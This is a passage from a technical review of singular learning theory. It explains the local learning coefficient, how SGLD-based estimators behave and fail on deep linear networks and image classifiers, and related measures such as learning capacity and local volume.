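If both matrices have rank 1, the loss is much flatter. In suitable coordinates, the true map, W₁ and W₂ each have a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Small changes to W₁ and W₂ affect the five entries in the first row and first column of the product to first order, so the Hessian has rank 5. The other four entries change only to second order. After a smooth change of coordinates, they are the entries of a product CD, where C and D are 2×2 matrices close to zero. C and D contain eight of the remaining 13 coordinates, and the other five don't affect the loss.

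The rest of the calculation finds the coefficient of the loss ‖CD‖², the sum of the squared entries of CD. Writing C as u·C′, where u is the size of C and C′ has size 1, turns the loss into u²·‖C′D‖². The volume element contains u³ because C has four weights, so the coordinate u gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The factor ‖C′D‖² is most degenerate where C′ has rank 1, and there it behaves like p² + q² + t²(v² + w²), where p, q, v and w are the entries of D in suitable coordinates and t measures how far C′ is from rank 1. The terms p² and q² contribute 1/2 each, and the last term contributes another 1/2 through t, for a total of 3/2. The coefficient of ‖CD‖² is the smaller of 2 and 3/2, so λ = 5/2 + 3/2 = 4.

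| Ranks of the two matrices | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 4 |

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives a formula for the LLC at any minimum of a deep linear network with equal widths, and it produces the same values of λ. Among minima with λ = 4, the Hessian rank ranges from 5 to 8. Any ball around one of these minima also contains minima where both matrices have rank 2. The low-loss volume around those rank-2 minima determines the exponent, but the Hessian at the centre of the ball carries no information about them.

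### How the coefficient changes with depth

For a fixed map, adding layers increases the number of weights but can lower λ. The following values come from Aoyagi's formula for a map of rank 10 and layers that are all 100 units wide:

| Matrices | Weights | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,177.5 |
| 90 | 900,000 | 2,997.5 |

Beyond 90 matrices, λ stays at 2,997.5. Each extra layer adds ways to block the 90 spare dimensions but can't reduce the 1,900 constraints that specify the map.

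Lau and colleagues plotted λ for many randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000. λ fell with depth although the number of weights grew. Part of that trend comes from how they drew the networks. The rank of a network's map can't exceed the width of its narrowest layer, and a deeper network is more likely to have a very narrow layer. The deeper networks therefore tended to compute maps of lower rank, which need fewer constraints at any depth. In the table above, the map's rank and the widths are fixed, and λ still falls by 40% with depth.

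### The estimator

The estimator uses the relation between volume and average loss. Suppose that the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ. The amount of weight space at an excess loss of exactly ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). If a sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·excess loss), the average excess loss of its samples is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ:

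λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w\*), with β = 1/log n.

Here w\* is the trained weight setting, n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the loss guides the sampler. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses β = 1, which would make the average excess loss about λ/n, no larger than the random differences between training loss and population loss. Setting β = 1/log n lets the sampler reach excess losses about log n times higher. Watanabe's work on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion showed that at this β, the average of n times the training loss matches the free energy to leading order. The random error in λ̂ shrinks slowly, at worst like 1/√(log n).

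The samples also have to stay near w\*. The LLC is defined using a ball around w\*, but a hard boundary is awkward for a sampler, so Lau and colleagues instead add a term (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² to the quantity the sampler tends to keep low, where γ is the localisation strength. They conjecture that this soft boundary gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples as follows:

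1. Start at w = w\*.
2. Pick a small batch of training examples, record their average loss L_m(w), and compute its gradient.
3. Change the weights by Δw = −(s/2)·[nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise, where s is the step size and the noise has variance s in each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Discard the early part of the run, known as the burn-in, and average the recorded losses from the rest.
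6. Subtract the loss at w\* and multiply by n/log n.

Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. With a million examples, the factor n/log n in step 6 is about 72,400, so an average excess loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of 724.

The estimator does not account for the multiplicity m. If m is greater than 1, its estimate of λ is too low by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the surface x²y², where λ is 1/2 and m is 2, perfect sampling within the square with a million examples would give about 0.42.

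### What the estimator counts on a quadratic loss

On a quadratic loss, the estimator's result can be worked out exactly. Let the excess loss be ½·Σ hᵢwᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i and w\* is at the origin. The sampler then draws from a distribution proportional to

exp(−½·Σ (nβhᵢ + γ)·wᵢ²).

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) in direction i. The average excess loss is ½·Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

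λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

Each direction adds a fraction between 0 and 1 to the effective parameter count 2λ̂. The fraction is close to 1 if the direction's curvature is well above γ/(nβ), 1/2 if the curvature equals γ/(nβ), and close to 0 if it is well below. So 2λ̂ is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds about γ/(nβ). The true LLC of this loss is half the number of directions with any positive curvature.

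For a million examples, the fractions are:

| Curvature h | Fraction when γ = 1 | Fraction when γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.00001 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The choice of γ doesn't matter much if every direction is either strongly curved or exactly flat. If the curvatures are spread evenly over many powers of ten, each tenfold increase in γ removes about the same number of directions from the count. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports such a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for a single trained model, measured at several sampler step sizes. It concludes that estimates are hard to compare exactly with theoretical values, and that they should be compared with each other only when the sampler settings are the same.

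David MacKay derived almost the same sum in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). His effective number of parameters is Σ eᵢ/(eᵢ + α), where eᵢ is the curvature of the log likelihood in direction i and α is the strength of a Gaussian prior. Replacing eᵢ with nβhᵢ and α with γ gives 2λ̂. MacKay's prior pulls the weights towards zero with a strength he infers from the data, whereas the localising term pulls them towards the trained weights with a strength the experimenter chooses. Multiplying by β also divides the influence of the data by log n.

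MacKay's number depends only on the Hessian, whereas SGLD samples using the actual loss and so can count directions with zero curvature. Suppose a single weight has excess loss w⁴. Its curvature at zero is zero, so MacKay's formula gives zero. With a million examples and γ = 1, the quartic term limits the sampler long before the pull has any effect, and λ̂ is close to the true value of 1/4. Once γ is far above √(nβ), about 270 here, the pull keeps the weight so close to zero that its loss hardly changes, and the estimate falls towards zero.

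### How estimates go wrong

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. On a quadratic loss, let k = nβh + γ be the total stiffness in one direction. The samples should have variance 1/k, but with step size s the variance settles at 1/(k(1 − sk/4)). If sk is 0.4, the direction's contribution is 11% too high. If sk is 2, it is twice the correct value, and at 4 or more the weights diverge. The stiffest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network. In practice, steps that are too large cause overestimates, sudden spikes in the loss, or numerical overflow.

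If the steps are too small or the chain is too short, the sampler underestimates λ because the weights have not yet spread out. After t small steps, the variance in a direction has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−skt) of its final value. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can indicate a significant underestimate.

Chain length thus creates a second cut-off besides γ. For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. By the formula above, the chain would not have spread out along directions with a stiffness much below 1,000 by the end. With γ = 1, the pull would need about 50 million steps to take full effect. At these settings, chain length, not γ, determines which weakly curved directions count. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard it as an open question what determines how far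 such chains explore in practice.

Lau and colleagues choose the step size using a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that uses the whole data set at every step. MALA accepts or rejects each proposed step with a probability that corrects for numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still calculate MALA's acceptance probability, for instance on one step in twenty. Lau and colleagues recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large, and a higher one means larger steps would save time. Their appendix mistakenly swaps these two adjustments, contradicting its own explanation of step size.

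A γ that is too large also causes underestimates, because the pull outweighs the gradient of the loss and the samples reflect the shape of the pull rather than the loss.

Negative estimates occur when the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w\*. This usually happens because w\* is not a minimum, for example because training stopped early. If the loss at w\* is 0.01 above the bottom of its basin and the pull is weak, the estimate can be too low by 0.01·nβ, or 724 with a million examples. The sampler can also move from a true minimum into a neighbouring region with lower loss, as happened with some solutions of the six-feature autoencoder. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ can prevent this, but each makes an underestimate more likely. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 and reducing the step size while lengthening the chain.

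### Tests on up to 100 million weights

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports that the first evidence established the estimator's accuracy only on toy models with two weights. In networks with about two million weights, that evidence showed only that repeated runs agreed with each other. Furman and Lau, as well as Lau and colleagues, therefore tested the estimator on random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million weights.

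For each network, they drew the number of layers and the widths at random and filled the matrices with Gaussian random numbers. They reduced a matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. The inputs were random vectors, and the network's own outputs were the correct answers. They set γ to 1 and discarded the first 90% of every chain. Each size class had its own step size, chosen by the rules above.

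| Approximate weights | Step size | Steps | Examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by 50,000 steps of gradient descent. The second case matters because in practice nobody knows the true weights, and the estimator uses the network's training data.

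Lau and colleagues show the relative errors only in a plot, without averages. Some runs failed because the chain diverged, so the reported accuracy covers only the chains that didn't diverge. They don't count these failures separately from runs that the computing budget ruled out. The acceptance probability also varied widely within a size class, because networks with very different losses shared one step size.

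The theoretical value was the global coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this is only a lower bound on the LLC at a randomly chosen minimum. The two can differ substantially, though Lau and colleagues didn't expect them to. In the example with two 100×100 matrices and a map of rank 10, the global value is 3,987.5, but the local value is 5,000 wherever one matrix is invertible. An estimator that returned the global value there would be 20% too low but would still appear perfect in this test. It is unknown how many of the random networks had such a gap.

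The data were also easier than real data because the target outputs contained no noise. The loss at the true weights was therefore exactly zero, and no other weights could have a lower loss, so the estimates there could not be negative.

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, using data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates, so SGLD's use of small batches did not distort the result. SGLD was also much faster on the larger data sets. The exact coefficient of this network is unknown, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to both samplers.

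They also checked whether the estimate stays the same when one layer's weights are scaled up and the next layer's are scaled down to compensate. The estimate stayed constant as the scaling varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they set a separate step size for each layer by hand to match the rescaling. This undoes most of the rescaling before the sampler starts, so the result doesn't show that a sampler with a single step size would be equally stable.

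Furman and Lau also followed a deep linear network through training from very small initial weights. Such a network first learns a low-rank map, then raises the rank in steps, and the loss drops suddenly at each step. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop.

### Comparing samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark of networks whose local learning coefficient (LLC) is known exactly. They constructed each network from matrices of chosen ranks and then mixed the coordinates at random, which changes the weights but not the LLC. At special minima, every matrix has the same rank as the true map, and the LLC equals the global learning coefficient. Generic minima have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Finding the exact LLC at a generic minimum takes a lot of computation, so those networks have at most about 10,000 weights, while networks at special minima have up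 to about 100 million.

The comparison covered plain SGLD and four other samplers. RMSProp-SGLD gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients, and a similar method is modelled on the Adam optimiser. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, use momentum.

At special minima, every sampler's average error was near zero at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and the Adam-like sampler were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They were also better at ranking networks by their true coefficients, and the ranking is enough for many applications. Their advantage was clearest at one million and ten million weights, and smaller at 100,000 and 100 million.

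Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When its steps are too large, it returns values far above d/2, the highest possible LLC for a network with d weights. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the recorded loss. On a small language model whose coefficient is unknown, plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values.

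In the smaller networks, the errors depended on how degenerate the minimum was. SGLD was accurate at generic minima but too low at special, more degenerate ones. RMSProp-SGLD and the Adam-like sampler were systematically too high at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. Researchers mostly use the LLC to compare minima that differ in degeneracy, and either bias would exaggerate the difference between them. SGHMC and SGNHT were the most accurate across both kinds of minima.

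No existing theorem guarantees that these samplers work on such networks. The standard proofs assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The loss of a network with N matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than that when N is two or more. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that a full-data version of SGLD diverges under these conditions. The chains in the benchmark give useful estimates because they stay near their starting point throughout the run, but the theory doesn't yet explain why they stay there.

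Other researchers have started to use deep linear networks for calibration. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) selects sampler settings by how well they reproduce the known coefficients, and also finds that RMSProp-SGLD works better than plain SGLD. Where no exact value exists, settings have to be judged by stability instead. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tries ranges of step sizes, γ and nβ on several training checkpoints and looks for values that keep the sampler stable on all of them. Adjusting nβ, instead of fixing it at n/log n, also moves the cut-off γ/(nβ), so two stable chains can count different sets of directions.

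### Why the results may not carry over to non-linear networks

Deep linear networks have unusually mild degeneracy. Their λ is always half the codimension of the solution set, but for other models half the codimension is only an upper bound. The bound is 1/2 for the surface x²y⁴, where λ is 1/4, and 1 for Watanabe's two-unit tanh network, where λ is 2/3. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" for this reason, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from them without accounting for this mildness. A sampler could count the constraints of a linear network correctly and still miscount directions in which the loss rises as a fourth or sixth power.

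The six-feature autoencoder is one of the few non-linear networks for which estimates can be compared directly with exact values, and the estimates were 6% to 16% too high. Nobody has an exact value for a deep non-linear network, and Furman and Lau say that testing the estimator's accuracy on such networks will require substantial new mathematics.

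## Image classifiers: how the count depends on the measurement settings

Nobody knows the exact LLC of an image classifier, so researchers can't check their estimates against it. They can compare networks with each other, or work out from the sampler's settings which directions an estimate counts.

### A network for handwritten digits

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The network had 1,863,690 weights and two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. They trained it for 200 passes through the data, which brought the error rate on the training images below one in 10,000.

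They trained the network 80 times with each of two optimisers, always on the same data. One was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The other was entropy-SGD, which is designed to find broad minima by lowering the free energy of a neighbourhood instead of the loss at a single point.

The estimates were around 1,000 for both optimisers and varied little between runs. The effective parameter count was therefore about 2,000, or 0.1% of the weights. Entropy-SGD gave lower estimates than SGD, as Lau and colleagues had expected. The free energy contains the term λ·log n, so entropy-SGD lowers roughly what the estimator measures. The result is a useful check on the estimator, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training favours a low LLC.

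The estimate also shows how much higher the loss was at the sampled weights than at the trained weights. With 60,000 examples, nβ is about 5,450, so an estimate of 1,000 means that the average loss was about 0.18 higher. A loss of 0.18 corresponds to a probability of about 83% for the correct digit, whereas the trained network gave the correct digit a probability close to 100% on nearly every training image. The sampled networks were still decent classifiers, but clearly worse than the trained one.

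### Training choices and ResNet18

Lau and colleagues also tested whether training choices that tend to improve accuracy on new images lower the estimated LLC. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They varied one choice at a time and ran each configuration with five random seeds.

| Choice | Range | Training steps | Lower estimates with |
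|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of training steps) | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | Higher rates |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | Smaller batches |
| Momentum (the share of the last step carried over) | 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | Higher momentum |
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | 0 to 0.1 | 15,000 or 50,000 | Stronger penalties |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum also went with higher test accuracy. The estimated LLC could distinguish the configurations, which the training loss could not do because it reached zero in most runs. Lau and colleagues got similar learning-rate and batch-size results when they repeated those experiments with a momentum of 0.9.

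Some of the difference in the estimates between batch sizes could come from the amount of training. Every network trained for 100,000 steps, so a network with batches of 16 passed through the data 32 times and one with batches of 1,024 passed through it 2,048 times.

Lau and colleagues had no true value to calibrate against in these experiments, so they compared only relative values. They therefore tuned the sampler once for each group of experiments and used the same settings for every network in the group. They removed the rare runs in which the estimate was negative or the chain diverged.

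### Which directions the settings count

Interpreting these estimates as absolute counts depends on the cut-off derived in the previous section. On a quadratic loss, a direction counts as half a direction when its curvature equals γ/(nβ), and as less when its curvature is lower. The figures below are calculated from the published settings, assuming a quadratic loss and ignoring the extra noise from small batches.

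For the MNIST network, γ was 100, ten times the highest value that Lau and colleagues recommend, and nβ was about 5,450, so the cut-off (γ/nβ) is about 0.018. For ResNet18, γ was 1 and nβ was about 4,620, so the cut-off is about 0.0002. Judging by these cut-offs alone, the ResNet18 measurement would detect curvatures about 85 times smaller than the MNIST measurement would.

The MNIST chains, which had 400 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵, were too short to reach equilibrium in a direction at the cut-off. The variance of the samples in that direction reaches only about 55% of its equilibrium value by the last step, and averages about 31% over the whole chain. If no early samples are discarded, the direction therefore adds about 0.16 to the effective parameter count instead of 0.5.

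The effect is much larger for ResNet18. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, a direction at the cut-off of 0.0002 reaches only about 0.1% of its equilibrium variance, so it adds almost nothing to the count. The table gives the curvature at which a direction counts half, first from γ alone and then also accounting for how far the chain has spread by its last step.

| Experiment | γ | Step size | Steps | Cut-off from γ alone | Cut-off at the last step |
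|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| ResNet18, learning rate and momentum | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| ResNet18, batch size | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| ResNet18, L2 regularisation | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 1.5 |

Chain length thus reverses the order, and the ResNet18 measurement is the less sensitive of the two. The cut-off is also about six times higher for the L2 experiments than for the learning-rate experiments, so the same trained network would get a lower estimate in the L2 group. Short chains are common in this field, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives 200 to 1,000 draws per chain as typical.

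Using the same settings for two networks doesn't make their estimates fully comparable. Suppose the second network has the same constrained directions and the same true LLC as the first, but a tenth of the curvature in each of those directions. With a cut-off of 0.25, directions with curvatures between 0.25 and 2.5 in the first network fall below the cut-off in the second, so the second gets a lower estimate.

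This could affect the learning-rate experiment. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent diverges in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. That limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 for 0.2. Higher learning rates may therefore lead to minima with lower curvature, and the estimate could fall even if the number of constrained directions stayed the same. The ResNet18 results are good evidence that these training choices make the loss flatter at the scale the sampler explored, but they don't establish that the exponent is lower.

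### What "constrained" means at a finite tolerance

In the definition of the LLC, the tolerance goes to zero, and any direction with positive curvature is fully constrained. A measurement has a finite tolerance and reach, so a direction counts as constrained if moving along it as far as the sampler would drift on a flat loss raises the loss by roughly 1/(2nβ) or more. That threshold is about 0.0001 in both experiments. By the end of a chain, the drift in each direction is about 0.06 for the MNIST network and 0.024 for ResNet18.

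The MNIST result therefore means that, at this reach, the data constrain the weights about as much as if they fully constrained 2,000 directions. The other 99.9% of directions aren't necessarily free, because the loss may curve upwards along many of them too gently for a chain of 400 steps to detect. A longer chain with a weaker pull would count more of them. An independent check would need a method that doesn't use the sampler, such as measuring how far engineers can compress the network.

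A classifier's loss is only approximately quadratic near the trained weights. A network that classifies every training image correctly can usually lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its last layer, so it never reaches an exact minimum. The loss's curvature can also be very small at the trained weights and grow quickly a short distance away, and then the sampler gives a higher count than the Hessian does.

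A sampler can also move so far from the trained weights that the measurement hardly depends on them. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that the documented sampler settings raised one language model's average loss from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 11.59 it reached with the loss gradient switched off.

### One network measured at several radii

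Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured how much the result changes with the sampler's reach. Cai trained five three-layer ReLU networks on MNIST and ran the sampler five times at each chosen point in training. The localisation radius h corresponds to 1/√γ, so doubling h divides γ by four.

Cai's estimator uses the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average, an approach that Imai proposed in 2019. If the low-loss volume grows as ε^λ, the excess loss of the samples has mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the variance by (nβ)² therefore also gives λ, without requiring the loss at the minimum. Small batches add noise to each recorded loss, which inflates the variance. Cai estimated this added variance by evaluating the loss on 512 separate batches at each sampled point, then subtracted it. After 40 epochs (passes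 through the data), the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at the standard radius.

The corrected estimates for the same networks were:

| Relative radius | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 840 | 894 |

At epoch 100, an eightfold increase in the radius raised the estimate from 70 to 894. The sampler's step size stayed fixed, so numerical error may account for some of the change. All these networks had a training loss of about 0.016, and they were the same in every row of the table.

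Cai also applied the usual estimator, based on the average loss, with three reference losses. The estimate rose from 253 at epoch 40 to 373 at epoch 100 when the reference was the loss at the trained weights. It fell from 117 to 91 when the reference was the lowest loss the sampler found during the run, and from 503 to 91 when the reference for both epochs was the lowest loss found around the final network. The choice of reference therefore determined whether the networks seemed to become more complex or simpler late in training.

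The choice of reference point matters because a network in the middle of training is usually on a slope. Cai works out the case of an exactly linear loss, which has no curvature. The sampler moves downhill, so the estimate based on the average loss is negative, while the estimate based on the variance is positive and has the same magnitude. This magnitude grows with the square of the radius. At epoch 1, the estimate relative to the current weights was −3,161.

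Cai therefore treats each value as a property of the network at a stated radius. The value can be treated as the LLC only if the network is at a minimum, the samples stay concentrated near that minimum and nβ becomes very large. The experiments cover only one type of network, so the size of these effects may differ in others.

### Learning capacity

Another approach is to make the amount of data the scale and measure how the count changes with it. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, start from the average loss on new data, U(n), after training on n examples. In Watanabe's theory this is approximately the best achievable loss plus λ/n. The slope of that curve is −λ/n², so multiplying the slope by −n² gives λ. The learning capacity is the same product at any finite n:

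C(n) = −n² · dU/dn

Like the LLC, the learning capacity is half of an effective parameter count.

The method needs no sampling around a trained network. For image classifiers, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari trained 100 networks at each of 14 data set sizes from 200 to 50,000, using four resampled data sets, five ways of holding out a fifth of the data and five random initialisations. They fitted a smooth S-shaped curve for C(n), because taking the slope directly would amplify small errors in the measured losses.

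| Network | Task | Weights | Learning capacity | Doubled, as a share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 units | MNIST, even or odd digit | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 1.5% |
| LeNet | MNIST, even or odd digit | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 1.1% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 3.5% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 3.9% |

The shares are small, as in the LLC experiments, but the uncertainty on the MNIST values is almost as large as the values. The learning capacity was lower for easier tasks. On synthetic data, the same network had a capacity of 1,117 when the inputs varied in many dimensions and 70 when they varied in only a few.

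The capacity was nearly constant for very small data sets, where different architectures had similar values, then rose sharply as the data grew and usually levelled off. For AllCNN it was still rising at 50,000 examples, so its value in the table isn't a limiting value. This growth fits the finite-tolerance reading, because a larger data set makes smaller differences in loss detectable and so constrains more directions.

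Chen, Chang and Chaudhari compared their results with a direct count of Hessian eigenvalues above ε/(2(n − 1)), where ε is the strength of a Gaussian prior. This threshold is a sharp version of the sampler's cut-off, γ/(nβ), and it also falls as n grows. The two measures were of the same order of magnitude. As the amount of data grew, they rose together for the network with one hidden layer (a rank correlation of 0.99), but the correlation for LeNet was 0.2 and could be due to chance.

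They also found that, at a given data set size, image classifiers with lower capacity tended to have lower test loss. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the capacity is calculated from the test loss curve. For language models trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the correlation was essentially zero.

Lau and colleagues describe the learning capacity as a finite-data version of the learning coefficient, but the LLC describes one trained network, whereas the learning capacity measures how a whole training procedure responds to more data. The learning capacity can even be calculated for random forests, which have no weight space. The link to λ also assumes Bayesian prediction, but these networks were trained by SGD. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari got much higher capacities when they used SGLD instead, and they suspect this is because SGLD spreads over a wider range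 of weights than SGD does.

### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. They chose this over the LLC because they want to compare networks that may lie far apart in weight space and to study every tolerance instead of only the limit at zero. They also want a measure that works away from a minimum without a localising pull and needs fewer samples than SGLD.

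The volume contains information that the exponent leaves out. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 constrained directions, and every curvature is four times higher in the second. Both have an LLC of 500, but at any small tolerance the low-loss region of the second network is half as wide in each direction, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But the volume, unlike the LLC, depends on the choice of coordinates.

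Scherlis and Belrose measure the change in a network's predictions instead of its loss, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative, so the trained weights are a minimum even early in training. The local volume covers the weight settings reachable in a straight line from the trained weights while the average divergence stays below a cut-off, normally 0.01.

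Some directions have no effect, such as the weights attached to pixels that are always blank, and these would make an ordinary volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore define the local volume as the probability that a random initialisation of the network would land in the region.

Their estimator works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cut-off.
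3. Add up the probability along this line, giving more weight to distant points because a cone widens as it extends. Without the initialisation weighting, the result is proportional to rⁿ, where n is now the number of weights.
4. Average the results over many directions.

The average is correct in principle, but a few very long directions dominate it, and random sampling almost never finds them. For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has a half-width of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the rest. The distance from its center to the edge in a random direction is nearly always about 1.4, but a ball of the same volume has a radius of about 3.2. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by about 350 orders of magnitude.

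To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for the change in sampling. In large networks, they identify these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. The estimate is still probably too low, but it is very unlikely to be much too high, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is therefore almost certainly better.

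The method was tested on a small digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image network called ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store a number. The figure is high partly because the volume is probably an underestimate, and partly because training can move weights to values that are very unlikely at initialisation.

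Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one ConvNeXt network normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller local volume. This difference appeared even when they measured the volume using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically. The poisoned network had a higher loss on all the image sets from early in training, but its volume was larger for much of training. It fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the poison set diverged strongly. In both ConvNeXt and Pythia 31M, the volume tended to shrink during training.

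Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cut-off. For Pythia 31M, and for ConvNeXt at cut-offs between 0.00001 and 0.01, the volume scaled roughly as the cut-off to the power n/2. This is the exponent of a regular model, in which every weight is fully constrained, and it is far above the LLC estimates for comparable networks. They suggest that KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the initialisation distribution limits the contribution of flat directions.

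The sampling method could also produce this exponent by itself. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 directions affect the predictions, all quadratically. Nearly every random line has some component along those 100 directions, so the distance to the cut-off is proportional to the square root of the cut-off. Raising that distance to the power of 1,000 gives an exponent of 500, while the true exponent is 50. A slope of n/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network has no degenerate directions.

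## Networks that can solve one task in different ways

Two networks with the same architecture can reach the same training loss through different internal solutions, which may behave differently on new data. Bayesian theory gives a rule for how much posterior probability each solution receives, based on its loss and its LLC. Researchers have used three small tasks to study whether gradient descent follows a similar rule, but the question remains open.

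### Internal model selection

Let A and B be two regions of weight space, each around its own minimum. The difference between their free energies is the logarithm of the posterior odds, the ratio of the Bayesian weights of the two regions. Without the smaller terms, it is

log(odds of A over B) ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

If the losses are equal, the first term is zero and the odds are n^(λ_B − λ_A), so the region with the lower LLC gets more weight. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection because it compares regions of a single model in the way Bayesian statisticians normally compare separate models.

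Even a small difference in LLC has a large effect. With a million examples, a solution whose LLC is lower by 100 has odds of (10⁶)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰, to 1 in its favor. A difference of 100 is only 200 effective parameters, which is small for a network with millions of weights.

The same difference can also outweigh a slightly worse fit. It amounts to 100·log(10⁶), or about 1,382 nats (units of natural log likelihood), which is about 0.0014 nats per example over a million examples. The simpler solution therefore gets more weight unless its loss is more than about 0.0014 nats higher. A loss gap of that size means that the probability it gives the right answers is about 0.14% lower on average, in relative terms.

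### The critical sample size

As in the six-feature autoencoder, more data eventually shift the weight from a simpler solution to a more accurate one. Without the smaller terms, the critical sample size, at which the two regions have equal weight, satisfies

log(n)/n = (difference in loss)/(difference in LLC).

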